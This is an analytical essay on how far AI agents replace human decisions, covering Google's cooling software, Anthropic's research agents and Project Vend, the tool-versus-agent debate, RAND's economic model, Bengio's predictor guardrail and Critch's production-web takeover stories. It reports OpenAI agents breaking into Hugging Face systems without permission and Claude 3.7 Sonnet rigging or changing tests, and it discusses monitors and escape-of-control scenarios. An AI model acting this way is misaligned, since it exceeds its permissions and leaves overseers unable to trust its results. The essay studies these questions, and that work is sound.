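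Even where scoring is easy, the score can contain a judgement about what matters. According to a customer statement published by Google Cloud, the retailer Coolblue used AlphaEvolve to forecast demand and set a strict penalty for forecasting too little. Somebody at Coolblue had decided that running out of stock was worse than having too much. Google opened AlphaEvolve to all its cloud customers in July 2026. *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems* (Beyer, 2026) describes the same division of labour, in which the customer provides a baseline algorithm and the goals, and AlphaEvolve searches for something better.

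Putting a program into use involves two steps. People approve the method, and the machine then applies it. Google's engineers decided once to install the new rule in Borg, and it has assigned jobs ever since without their approving each one. *Solving virtual machine puzzles* (Worah and Maas, 2025) describes another addition to Borg that works this way, a trained model that predicts how long each job will last. Borg has used these predictions to choose machines since early 2024. Each prediction takes about nine millionths of a second, too fast for anybody to review. But the engineers built the model into Borg, so every new version of it has to pass the same tests as any other change to the code.

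### AI research at Anthropic

Research should be harder to hand over than cooling or routing, because much of the work is deciding what to try. Anthropic runs a standard test on each new Claude model that removes this difficulty. The model is given code that trains a small AI system and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an average speed-up of about 3 times for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and about 52 times for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times.

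The rise is impressive, but the multiple depends on how slow the original code was, and the human figure does not show how far a researcher could get in a month. Anthropic designed and ran the test and published the results itself. People also set the goal and the measure in advance, so Claude only had to find a solution.

In another project, Anthropic left agents much more to decide. It asked them whether a weaker model could reliably supervise a stronger one, and they proposed hypotheses, designed experiments and shared their findings with each other. Their score was the fraction they closed of the gap between how well the weak supervisor does alone and how well the strong model does when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of roughly $18,000. However, the result did not carry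 over cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric.

Some evidence suggests that Claude is getting better at choosing what to work on next. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction and asked various Claude models what they would have done. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged which next step was better. The best model of November 2025 beat the researcher 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time. Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher's choice had room for improvement, so these figures do not show that Claude has better judgement than the researchers. Anthropic also reports that large gaps remain in Claude's ability to choose goals.

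In September 2026 Anthropic published a broader measure, its R&D Automation Index. It uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI, which divides AI research into more than sixty tasks and rates how far AI automates each one from 0 to 5. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, AI "leads" the task, completing most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and reached level 5 in none of the work measured. A level 5 system would identify a problem, work out what to do, develop and test a solution, and put it into use with no human involvement. Even this top level covers only three of the four decisions, because it leaves out the choice of measure.

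Anthropic built the index from internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledged that the field has no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI's work carries risks. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's earlier risk report, from February, and found that its staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of the sample size and the framing of the questions. That criticism concerns a different document, but it is a good reason to want independent checks on the 26% figure.

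The same disclosures show that people approve little of this work step by step. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. An automated monitor checked each action before it took effect, and Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that it blocked about one decision in 47,000. There were more than a billion decisions that month, so it blocked over 21,000. A second automated system reviewed what the agents had done and sent about 50 cases a week to people. Software approved or blocked nearly every individual action, although a person supervised the larger task.

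### Project Vend

Running a shop means dealing with suppliers, customers and people who want something for nothing, and no evaluator scores each sale. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, put an agent built on Claude in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, made up of a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. According to the instructions quoted in Willison's *Project Vend*, the agent's task was to "generate profits" by stocking popular products, and it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. People had therefore chosen the measure of success, but in the first phase, as Anthropic describes it, the agent decided what to stock, what to charge, when to reorder and how to answer customers.

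The agent lost money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, it only said it would keep the request in mind. After somebody asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, it began stocking metal cubes and selling them for less than it had paid. Customers talked it into giving them discount codes. When an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for the staff discount, it said it would drop the codes, then brought them back within days. For a while it told people to send payments to an account that did not exist, and it once promised to deliver goods in person while wearing a blue blazer.

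Anthropic suspects that Claude made many of these mistakes because training it to be helpful had given it a strong tendency to do what people asked. Claude repeatedly followed that tendency even though its instructions called for profit. In this case, naming profit as the measure was not enough to make the system pursue it.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that loss-making weeks had largely disappeared by the later part of the second phase, as the business spread to New York and London. But it is hard to tell what caused the improvement. Anthropic had switched to newer models and added software for tracking customers, stock and costs. It had also instructed the agent to research prices and delivery times before making an offer, which was among the most useful changes. Employees had also grown tired of pressing for deals.

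Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. Anthropic notes that the two agents ran on the same model and shared many weaknesses. Both agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead, until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such deals. The shopkeeping agent also tried to hire a security guard for less than California's minimum wage.

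Throughout the second phase, the agent could not pay suppliers itself, so it had to check with a person before buying anything. People also delivered the goods, stacked the shelves and rescued the agents from awkward situations with customers. Anthropic concluded that the agents still needed a lot of human support. Of these cases, the shop comes closest to handing over everything except the measure, and it has the weakest results. It also does not show an efficiency gain, because nobody compared the agent with a human shopkeeper doing the same job.

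### Which decisions machines have taken over

People do not always keep control over which problems AI works on, even when they mean to. In August 2026, METR reported that OpenAI agents had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test, though nobody had set them that target. Ghaffary adds in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some training after discovering the intrusion. OpenAI had given the agents their original task, but they took on a new problem in pursuit of it without permission.

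| Case | Measure | Problem | Solution | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google cooling, 2016 | People | People | Machine | People |
| Google cooling, 2018 | People | People | Machine | Machine, within set limits |
| AlphaEvolve | People | People | Machine | People install the program, which then runs by itself |
| Claude-led research at Anthropic | People | Mostly people | Mostly machine | Machine, under supervision |
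| Project Vend | People, but training pulled against it | Largely machine | Machine | Machine, except for purchases |

Premise 1 is well supported for technical work that software can score. In such work, AI systems now find solutions that experts had missed, and they apply many of them without human approval of individual actions. There is much less evidence for the premise elsewhere. Anthropic's agents still depend on people to choose most of the goals, and people had to step in when customers took advantage of the AI shopkeeper.

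People chose the measure in all these cases, and a sceptic could fairly call that the most important decision. But premise 1 claims only that people make few of the decisions, and one choice of measure can govern many later actions. Google's engineers chose energy use once, and the software at each site could then act on that choice about 105,000 times a year, even if nobody had recently checked whether it was still the right measure.

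## AI as a tool and AI as an agent

Premise 2 is that AI systems with permission to act produce larger efficiency gains than systems that only advise. Google's switch from AI advice to direct AI control of its chillers fits this premise, but one company's experience cannot show that it holds in general. Researchers were arguing about the question years before Google's first trial.

### Karnofsky's two sets of instructions

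The argument began over safety. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained why he would not recommend donations to the institute, a nonprofit that studied the dangers of very capable AI. One of his objections was that the institute assumed such an AI would be an agent.

Karnofsky described two programs that each calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool shows it to a person, along with its likely effects and other actions that scored well. A programmer can leave out the step of acting if it can be separated from the calculation. Nearly all existing software allows this, and Karnofsky expected the same of much more capable AI, though he was not highly confident that intelligence can always be divided this way.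 He called it a category error to say that such a tool "wants" anything, and so saw no reason to expect it to deceive its users.

Some people had told Karnofsky that even a tool must gather data, which is already a kind of action. He answered that it could work with the data it had and recommend collecting more. People could then drop any human review that experience showed added nothing. He proposed this only for data collection, but Google later did much the same with its chillers. By his own account, then, a tool can gradually turn into something like an agent as people drop reviews.

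Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the institute, responded in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, where he preferred to call the proposal a "planning Oracle". An oracle here is an AI that only answers questions. The name emphasizes how much the two programs share, since a system that plans must search through actions and their consequences whether or not it then acts.

"Tool" has since acquired another meaning. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses the word for a system that does only what people tell it to do, and argues that current AI does not fit this definition. Its main example is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 Anthropic model. When users asked for code that would pass a set of tests, the model sometimes wrote code that returned the expected answers, or changed the tests. Nobody had asked for this, but training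 rewards cheating that goes unnoticed. In an online discussion, *What exactly is the difference between a "tool" and an "agent"*, one participant suggested that an agent has its own goals while a tool has somebody else's. He then wondered how the two could differ inside a machine, since a programmer might give both the same goal.

| System | Acts without approval of single steps? | Does only what people tell it? |
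|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes | Yes |
| Map application | No | Yes |
| Self-driving car that works properly | Yes | Yes |
| Chatbot that invents an answer when told to admit ignorance | No | No |
| Coding agent that rigs its tests | Yes | No |

Premise 2 is about permission to act, which is covered in the middle column. Taking that permission away from a system does not make it obedient, and an obedient system may still act thousands of times a day.

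### A map, a car and an adviser nobody contradicts

Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes, displays the best one and leaves the driving to the user. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, independent researcher Gwern Branwen disputes this example. Google earns money when people use the app, presumably tests different versions on them, and receives data from drivers who have followed its directions. Branwen calls the result a "secret agent". The route calculation is still a tool, but the company, software and drivers together try things out, measure what happens and adjust.

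Advice can also affect the world without any such loop. Suppose 4,000 drivers cross a town each morning by two routes. Each route has a wide road that always takes 45 minutes and a narrow one that takes a minute for every 100 cars on it. With 2,000 drivers on each route, every trip takes 65 minutes. A back street joins the two narrow roads, and a driver who used it alone would need only 40 minutes, so a navigation app recommends it to everyone. All 4,000 drivers then use both narrow roads, and the trip takes 80 minutes. Switching back doesn't help, because a trip that includes a wide road now takes 85. This is Braess's paradox, and Branwen notes that people regularly accuse navigation apps of causing it, especially in Los Angeles.

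A self-driving car is easier to classify as an agent, because the passenger picks the destination but the car makes every steering and braking decision. This is true even if it always goes where she asked. A tool would display "brake now" and wait for her to agree.

The distinction between tool and agent is hardest to draw when people always take the software's advice. If an operator carries out every recommendation from the cooling software for a year, the building ends up with almost the same settings as if the software had controlled the chillers. She still makes a difference if she would refuse a dangerous recommendation, but a year of agreement does not show whether she would. Whether the software is a tool or an agent therefore depends partly on the operator, and the same software can be a tool in one building and an agent in another.

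### The cost of waiting for a person

Branwen argues on economic grounds that an agent saves the time a person would spend on approval, and that the saving grows as the software improves. The argument rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If people account for a fraction *h* of the time each decision takes, speeding up everything else can multiply the rate of decisions by at most 1/*h*. For example, if a human supervisor causes half the delay in a share-trading program, faster software can at most double its speed.

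Suppose the cooling software needs 60 seconds to work out new settings and the operator needs 60 seconds to approve them. Removing her from the process would double its speed. If an upgrade then cuts the software's time to one second, the operator still works as well as before, but her approval takes up 60 of the 61 seconds, and removing her would make the process 61 times faster.

People also make mistakes of their own. Branwen describes "advanced chess", in which each player uses a chess program. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, people mostly picked from moves the program suggested. By about 2007, in Branwen's account, players increasingly won because of human errors, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

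Chess suits this argument unusually well because success is easy to measure and a bad move loses only a game. Elsewhere, the saving from removing human approval has to cover the errors a person would have caught. If each approval costs *c* and has probability *q* of catching an error that would cost *L*, removing it saves money only when *c* > *qL*. Suppose each approval of a chiller setting costs £1 of an operator's time, and she stops one bad setting in a thousand. If a bad setting wastes £200 of electricity, each check saves 20p on average, and the landlord should drop the checks. If it would wreck a £50,000 chiller, each check saves £50 on average, and he should keep them.

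How often people have to approve something matters too. Approving each of the cooling software's decisions would be a full-time job, but removing the single approval that put AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule to work would have saved almost no effort. Premise 2 is therefore strongest where actions are frequent and mistakes do little harm, and much weaker for a decision like closing a factory, where a week of deliberation matters little compared with the consequences. Branwen accepts that law and fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but adds that "the pressure will always be there".

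### Learning by acting

Branwen also argues that agents should become better than tools even at answering questions, because agents can choose what to learn from. Suppose a chiller starts to waste power above some unknown setting between 0 and 1,000. A program given only the settings operators happen to use needs about a thousand readings to locate the threshold to within one unit. A program that picks its own settings can try 500, then 250 or 750, and finish in about ten readings, because ten halvings divide the range by 1,024. In this kind of problem, the number of readings needed to reach an acceptable error *ε* grows in proportion to 1/*ε* for the passive program, but only to log(1/*ε*) for the one that chooses.

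Branwen finds the same advantage at every level of an AI system. A neural network can concentrate on the most relevant parts of its input and spend more computation on hard cases. During training, software can select the most instructive examples or request new ones. It can also search for better network designs. Outside the computer, a system can run experiments to learn about situations that never appear in records of experts' work because experts avoid them. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, reached professional level by learning to predict the moves in human games, then surpassed all human players by playing against itself.

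He also offers a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always decline to act, in which case it is a tool. The proof assumes the agent has enough data to learn when not to act. It also leaves out the harm an agent may do while learning, which is the reason people wanted tools.

A larger difficulty is that most of these methods don't require acting on anything outside the computer. A network can focus on part of a sensor reading without controlling a chiller. AlphaGo played its millions of practice games in software, and could have shown its chosen moves to a person afterwards. A tool in Karnofsky's sense could use nearly all of these methods and still leave the final action to someone else. The learning argument supports premise 2 only where no good simulation exists and the system has to learn by trying things on a real plant, market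 or group of people. The cooling system that Luo and colleagues tested was in that position, since it occasionally chose settings whose effects were uncertain to learn from them.

YouTube is an example in which the thing being controlled is an audience. It replaced software that predicted which video people would watch next with a system that accounted for what happened after each recommendation. Branwen quotes a researcher who called this the site's biggest launch improvement in two years and said, "We can really lead the users toward a different state". The system still only makes recommendations, which viewers are free to ignore.

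### Whether a tool would ask to become an agent

Branwen expects people to turn tools into agents. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, argued in *Tools want to become agents* that the tool itself might propose the change. If someone asks a tool for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources available, one of those resources is the AI, which may be faster and more capable than anything else its owner has. For almost any goal, the best plan would then be to let the AI pursue it directly. The plan might do this indirectly, by copying the software into a new system or by getting people to consult the tool often and always follow its recommendations.

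A commenter objected that tools are passive, and said that a tool told to do something and then stop will stop. The commenter's example was Google Maps, which does not give directions to Timbuktu when asked for directions to Tunbridge Wells. Armstrong replied that a tool told to "suggest a plan and stop" could still suggest a plan that would make it an agent.

Armstrong is right about that much, and his point doesn't require the tool to have a motive. A travel planner that ranks journeys by speed could put "let the car drive itself" at the top because it is fastest. But he goes on to say that the tool might be "motivated to mislead us" about its plan. That motive would have to come from something other than the ranking, such as training that rewarded plans for being accepted. Armstrong describes the argument as "somewhat weaker" than a related one about other kinds of AI, and says that how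 far his simple example applies to real systems remains open.

What the tool can propose also matters. Software that searches over chiller settings cannot propose that it run the chillers itself, because that is not a chiller setting. A language model asked how to cut the electricity bill could easily suggest letting the software run them. A tired operator could too, and at Google it was the operators who complained about the workload.

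### RAND's Tool World and Agent World

Unlike these arguments, *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), written for the American research organisation RAND, tries to estimate what agents are worth. It simulates two imaginary economies from 2025 to 2045. In Tool World, AI makes people more productive but never replaces a worker. In Agent World, agents can do any job a person can, including research, and firms create more of them by buying computers.

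Output *Y* depends on physical capital *K* (buildings and machines), the level of technology *A* and the number of human workers *L*:

Tool World: *Y* = *K*<sup>0.35</sup> × (*A* × *L*)<sup>0.65</sup>

Agent World: *Y* = *K*<sup>0.35</sup> × (*A* × (*L* + *ωN*))<sup>0.65</sup>

Here *N* is the number of agents and *ω* is the number of human workers each agent equals. If there are as many agents as workers and each agent does the work of one person, the labour term doubles and output rises by about 57% (2<sup>0.65</sup> ≈ 1.57) before technology improves. Technology also improves faster, because agents add to the number of researchers. In Tool World, AI can raise a human researcher's output by 10% to 90%, but the number of researchers still depends on the number of people.

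Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times, drawing the uncertain quantities at random from wide ranges.

| | Mean growth per year | Median growth per year | Mean economy in 2045 (no AI = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

On average, Agent World grows 3.8 percentage points a year faster than Tool World (the median gap is 2.6), and its economy is about 3.6 times as large by 2045. A few runs with explosive growth account for much of the 3.6 figure. With a gap of 2.6 points, an economy growing at 4.6% a year would be only about 1.65 times as large after 20 years as one growing at 2.0%. But in some runs Agent World finishes several orders of magnitude ahead, and a single run in which it is 1,000 times larger adds about 1 to the average ratio across 1,000 runs. In about 2% of runs, Tool World finishes slightly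 ahead because agents are inefficient and computers are scarce.

Sytsma calls the direction of the result unsurprising, because the model ties Tool World to the growth of the human population, which slows from 0.7% to 0.5% a year, and frees Agent World from that limit. The model also makes every agent at least as productive as an average worker, though Sytsma concedes that existing systems may not be. It assumes that the agents are safe and the transition is frictionless, and it sets no explicit limit on their electricity. The gap between the two worlds therefore estimates an incentive, namely how much a government or company might hope to gain if everything went well, and Sytsma does not offer it as a forecast.

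It is also an incentive for a broader range of AI than premise 2 describes. Software that does the work of nine dispatchers and leaves the tenth to press "approve" is a tool in Karnofsky's sense, since a person still decides. Tool World excludes such software, because AI never replaces workers there. Most of the 3.8 points come from a labour force that firms can copy, and the model does not separate out how much of that gain firms would lose by keeping a few people to approve the copies' work.

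The incentive to use AI as an agent depends on how much of the research workforce agents make up. Growth barely improves when their share is less than a quarter. When it is 90% or more, annual growth is far higher by 2045, though the report puts the difference at more than 15, 25 and 30 percentage points in different places. If agents could start to replicate themselves a year earlier, the gain would be worth about 60% of a year's national output. In the same model, however, keeping AI as a tool would be the better choice over the period if it brought safety or stability benefits worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times the output of 2025. Sytsma considers that a fairly low bar if the alternative carries any risk of catastrophe.

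### The case for less agency

Branwen lists *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), by Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, among the opposing views, and summarises it as claiming that narrow tools will win out economically despite the benefits of agency. Instead of a single general agent, Drexler proposes a large collection of AI services that each do a bounded job. AlphaEvolve fits this description well, since a customer brings one problem and gets back one program. But a narrow system can still act without human approval, as Google's cooling software does when it sets the chillers. Companies have also begun to use one general model for many jobs, as Anthropic does with Claude in research and shopkeeping, although they can still give it narrow permissions in each.

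The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants to keep agency out of the most capable systems. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a "Scientist AI", which would form theories to explain its data and use them to answer questions with probabilities. It could help scientists, check the actions that agents propose, and assist in building more capable AI. They argue that such predictions are enough to design good experiments without an agent. If they are right, people could run the experiments themselves, and Branwen's learning argument would be much weaker.

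A forecast can also change what it forecasts, for instance when a prediction about an election sways voters. To remove any incentive for the AI to steer events, Bengio and colleagues suggest asking it to predict what would happen if its answer had no effect. This would be a mistake in the town with the back street. A map that ignored the effect of its own advice would predict a 40-minute journey for all 4,000 drivers, but the journey would take them 80 minutes.

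In a later version, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), Bengio, Richardson and colleagues instead let the system forecast the effects of its own answers but never let those effects influence its training. They would also label most source text as someone's claim, so that the system learns to explain people's goals instead of adopting them. Ordinary software around the predictor would supply any agency, and the predictor would act as its guardrail. For each proposed action, the software compares the odds of harm with the odds if it did nothing, and blocks the action when the logarithm of their ratio exceeds a set threshold. For example, if an action raises the chance of harm from 0.1% to 1%, the odds rise about tenfold and the natural logarithm of the ratio is about 2.3, so a threshold of 2 would block it.

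Bengio and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. To hide a serious harm, the predictor would have to underestimate risk in a coordinated way across many questions. Such patterns are rare among all possible predictors, and training does not reward them. The proof does not cover ordinary mistakes or deliberate misuse. The labelling step has a list of requirements but no finished algorithm yet. *AI Safety* (2026) treats the predictor as one component among several and would add independent verification and operational controls.

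Adopting this proposal means accepting more of premise 2 than its name suggests. A fast automatic guardrail replaces a person's approval with a machine's. This removes most of the human delay that limits speedup under Amdahl's law, so an agent could keep nearly all its speed. The guardrail may well be safer than an exhausted operator, but people would have to trust its predictor and choose the threshold well.

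Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), at the AI company Hugging Face, rank AI systems on five levels in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*. At the lowest level, a model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the model chooses between branches of a program. At the third, it decides how to use a given function, and at the fourth, it controls which steps to take and when to stop. At the highest, it writes and runs new code "beyond predefined constraints". Mitchell and colleagues oppose only this last level and accept agents over which people keep some control.

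Mitchell and colleagues examined how more autonomy would affect 14 values, including privacy, safety and truthfulness. They found that risks to people rise as users hand over control. Efficiency could rise or fall, because an accurate agent saves time while an inaccurate one leaves people to correct a long chain of errors. Their conclusion is a reasoned judgement based on product descriptions, surveys, case studies and earlier research, not a count of accidents. Their most telling example is from 1980, when American computers falsely reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles. People found the error by comparing the warning with other systems. Such checks are worth keeping even if they almost never catch anything, because the loss, *L*, would be a nuclear war.

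### What companies have done, and whether a limit could hold

Since 2025 the large AI companies have made agents a priority. If Anyone Builds It collects their announcements from that year: OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman expected the first agents to "join the workforce", Microsoft devoted its developer conference to the "age of AI agents", and Google presented an agent that learns a task after a single demonstration. These announcements are weak evidence of what customers gain, because the companies are selling the agents. Anthropic's heavy use of agents in its own research is stronger evidence, because that research suffers if the agents do badly.

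Companies have been more careful about letting agents spend money. Mitchell and colleagues reported in early 2025 that technology companies were holding back from agents that could make purchases by themselves, because an agent with access to a bank account could empty it. Anthropic's shopkeeping agent likewise had to ask a person before it bought anything. This is roughly what one would expect if firms weigh the burden of requiring approval against the errors it prevents.

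A general rule that AI may only advise would be hard to enforce. Karnofsky observes that a programmer can easily replace "execute" with "display", but the reverse is also easy, and anyone with access to a capable model can write the few lines of code that turn its advice into action. An inspector would also struggle to tell a real adviser from an AI whose user approves everything it suggests. Mitchell and colleagues' top level is easier to recognise, but ordinary coding agents already write and run new code, so the distinction depends entirely on the constraints around them.

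An organisation can also gradually back away from its own promise of human approval. Branwen gives the example of the American armed forces, which had insisted that a person would always authorise a drone's attack. He says the air force could not recruit and keep enough operators, and that by 2019 Pentagon documents were discussing autonomous weapons that people could only audit afterwards.

Limits on particular actions are more promising, especially when someone other than the agent's owner enforces them. A bank can refuse a payment that no person has signed, and a chiller's own controller can reject a setting outside its range, whatever software sent it. The agent can still act freely within such limits, so they sacrifice only part of the efficiency gain, but a firm's rivals may choose to operate without them and keep all of it.

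## How competition can produce gains that no one directs

Premise 3 starts from the claim that competition leads organisations to allow AI to act. This could happen even if no manager intended it. Armen Alchian's *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950) explains how a market can end up full of relatively efficient firms even when none of them aims at efficiency.

Economics textbooks usually assume that firms maximise profit. Alchian, an American economist, pointed out that a manager who cannot foresee the results of a decision cannot do this. Each option could turn out well or badly, and the one with the higher average profit may also carry the greater risk of ruin. But firms that make money still survive while the others disappear, whether their results came from reasoning or luck.

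Alchian imagined thousands of travellers setting out from Chicago on roads picked at random, only one of which has petrol stations. Before long, everyone still moving is on that road. These drivers were only lucky, though an observer might call them wise. Alchian wrote that such survivors may seem to have adapted to their environment when "the environment has adopted them".

His example from business is a rise in wages. Even if every employer tells a researcher that wages don't affect how many people he hires, firms that happen to use less labour per machine will have lower costs and a better chance of surviving, so the average firm ends up using less labour. Competition could reduce human approval in the same way. Some landlords might buy chillers with automatic control simply because the salesman was persuasive. If electricity bills are large enough to determine which landlords stay in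 business, automatic control will become more common, even if no landlord weighed it against employing an operator.

Real managers have intentions, and Alchian added these back in after first leaving them out. Managers mostly copy whatever successful firms seem to have in common, which saves them from defending a decision of their own. Some copy badly and accidentally find something better. Imitation speeds up the process because a practice can spread without any firm going bankrupt.

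Alchian acknowledged that this proves little. A firm only has to be better than its actual rivals, so a lazy firm will do well if its rivals are lazier. The market also selects only from what firms have tried, so a clever mixture of human and machine decisions cannot win if nobody tries it. Long survival may also be luck. Alchian used an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, and each pair stops when the winner of the first toss no longer leads. After ten years of eight-hour days, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. So if the leading companies of the 2030s all run on agents, that alone won't show that agents made them successful.

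### Ellul and his critics

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul reached a more sweeping conclusion in *The Technological Society*, first published in French in 1954. He used "technique" to mean any rationally developed method that is the most efficient of its time, including machines, accounting, advertising and public administration. Ellul argued that technique now spreads by its own logic. Once a method is measurably better than the others, the engineer or official who adopts it hardly makes a choice, because any alternative looks irrational. This is a strong form of technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society adapts to it.

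Ellul's claim covers more kinds of organizations than Alchian's. Alchian's argument depends on losses that can close a firm, so it explains little about a tax office. Ellul expected a tax office to adopt the efficient method too, because its staff would believe in the method.

The American political theorist Langdon Winner took Ellul seriously, but his 1980 essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* gives one of the best-known counterexamples. In the 1880s, Cyrus McCormick's reaper factory in Chicago installed new iron-moulding machines. They made worse castings than the skilled moulders had, at a higher cost. But unskilled workers could run them, so McCormick could get rid of the moulders who had organised a union. The company abandoned the machines after three years, by which time the union was gone. Anyone who saw only the new machines would have assumed they were there to cut costs.

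The philosopher Andrew Feenberg pointed out that nineteenth-century factory owners built machines for children to operate and warned that banning child labour would be ruinous. After the law changed, engineers designed machines for adults, and manufacturers today don't consider it inefficient to go without child workers. The historian David Noble made a similar point about machine tools. After the Second World War, engineers could automate a lathe by recording a skilled machinist's movements and playing them back, or by having office staff write a program. Noble argued that managers and the US Air Force backed the second method partly because it took control away from the shop floor, and not because anyone had shown it to be cheaper.

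These cases are strong evidence against Ellul's idea that one best method exists and wins by itself. They are weaker evidence against Alchian. A mill owner who stopped hiring children ten years before the ban would have had higher costs than the mill next door, and he lacked the legislature's power to change what counted as efficient. People do choose which efficiencies count, but those who choose are often legislators, large buyers or owners with money to spare, and ordinary competitors have to accept their choices.

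### The production web

The best-known account of where such pressure could lead with AI is a set of short stories by Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley. In his *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), software companies begin to sell a "management assistant" that recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that the assistant can direct their staff without them. Companies that do not use it fall behind. Heavily automated companies negotiate faster, and a group of them in materials, construction, utilities and manufacturing increasingly trade with one another. Within a few years this "production web" needs nothing from outside, and most of its human workers have retired on generous terms.

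Critch retells the production web story with different details. In one version engineers lose their jobs before managers do, and in another the banks automate themselves instead of being replaced. Each version ends with people unable to stop the companies and eventually unable to survive. He compares this to friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the others keep going and she catches up, and it hardly matters who walks in front. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one whose result does not depend on who carries out each step. In the production web, competition to produce more keeps the process going, so persuading one company to slow down would achieve little. It might be easier to change the rules for all of them.

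Each move in the story is sensible for the company that makes it, but also depends on a condition that Critch mostly takes for granted.

| Step in the story | Assumption it needs |
|---|---|
| Software takes over managers' and engineers' jobs | It can do the whole job, including the parts nobody can score |
| Companies that keep people fall behind | Removing people saves more than the extra mistakes cost |
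| Automated companies trade mainly with each other | Speed matters more to them than price or trust |
| Their trade becomes self-sufficient | Robots can mine, build, transport and repair everything the web needs |
| The web stops serving people | Owners can no longer direct the companies or take out the profits |

The first assumption goes well beyond what agents have shown they can do so far, as Anthropic's loss-making shop suggests. The third and fourth assumptions concern robots and contracts as much as AI models. Premise 3 doesn't depend on either of these two assumptions, because companies could hand decisions over to AI while still selling everything they make to people.

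The last assumption is the most disputed. Critch writes that the companies' true objectives are large, opaque networks of parameters that were tuned to yield productive business practices when the software was new. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) gives a slightly more specific version, in which the software learned by imitating human business leaders and so pursues a vague mixture of profit, size, market share and status. An obvious objection is that a company whose AI did what its shareholders wanted could be just as automated and fast, and would still pay them dividends.

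Companies that reinvest everything might outcompete companies that pay dividends, but this effect is weak. Suppose most companies reinvest 99% of their income, one reinvests 95%, and growth rates are proportional to reinvestment. By the time the others have grown 10,000-fold, that company has grown about 6,900-fold. It has lost less than a third of its market share, even though the economy has changed enormously.

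A defender of the story could answer that companies lose more by consulting people than by paying them. A board might meet its AI chief executive every week at first. Then it notices that rivals close deals while it is still reading its briefing papers, so it tells the software to go ahead without asking. The software is following instructions, but the company gradually makes more decisions that the board would not have made. Every board might wish that the others would stop delegating in this way. Whether boards give up decisions like this depends on how much a company gains when its software doesn't have to ask.

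### How fast the pressure works

A small calculation shows how much depends on the size of that gain. Suppose automated firms hold 10% of a market and firms that keep human approval hold the rest, so the odds are 1 to 9. If sales grow by 3% a month at the automated firms and 2% at the others, the odds rise by a factor of 1.03/1.02, or about 1% a month. The automated firms have half the market when the odds reach 1 to 1. If the odds grow by a fraction *a* each month, this takes

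*t* = ln 9 / ln(1 + *a*) months.

| Monthly growth in the odds | Months to half the market | In years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2,198 | 183 |
| 1% | 221 | 18 |
| 5% | 45 | just under 4 |
| 10% | 23 | about 2 |

Going from half the market to 90% takes just as long. At 5% a month, a firm that waits four years will find the market transformed. But at 0.1%, its managers and their successors will have retired long before the delay matters, and something else will probably have changed the industry first.

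Saving 1% of costs by dropping approval can add much less than 1% to a firm's monthly growth. Suppose a firm needs £4 of equipment and stock for every £1 of monthly sales, and spends everything it saves on expanding. A saving of 1p per £1 of sales then buys 0.25% more capacity a month, and the automated firms need 880 months, or 73 years, to reach half the market. But if the firm instead cuts its price by a penny, and customers will switch for a penny, it could take most of the market in weeks. The pressure created by the same saving can therefore range from almost none to overwhelming, depending on the trade.

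The growth factor is also unlikely to stay fixed. Rivals may copy the automated firms, as Alchian expected, which would bring automation to half the market sooner. The first firms to automate may also be those with the most to gain from it, so the advantage would shrink as automation spreads to the rest. Many firms take years to reorganise their work around a new technology.

### Prices that nobody agreed on

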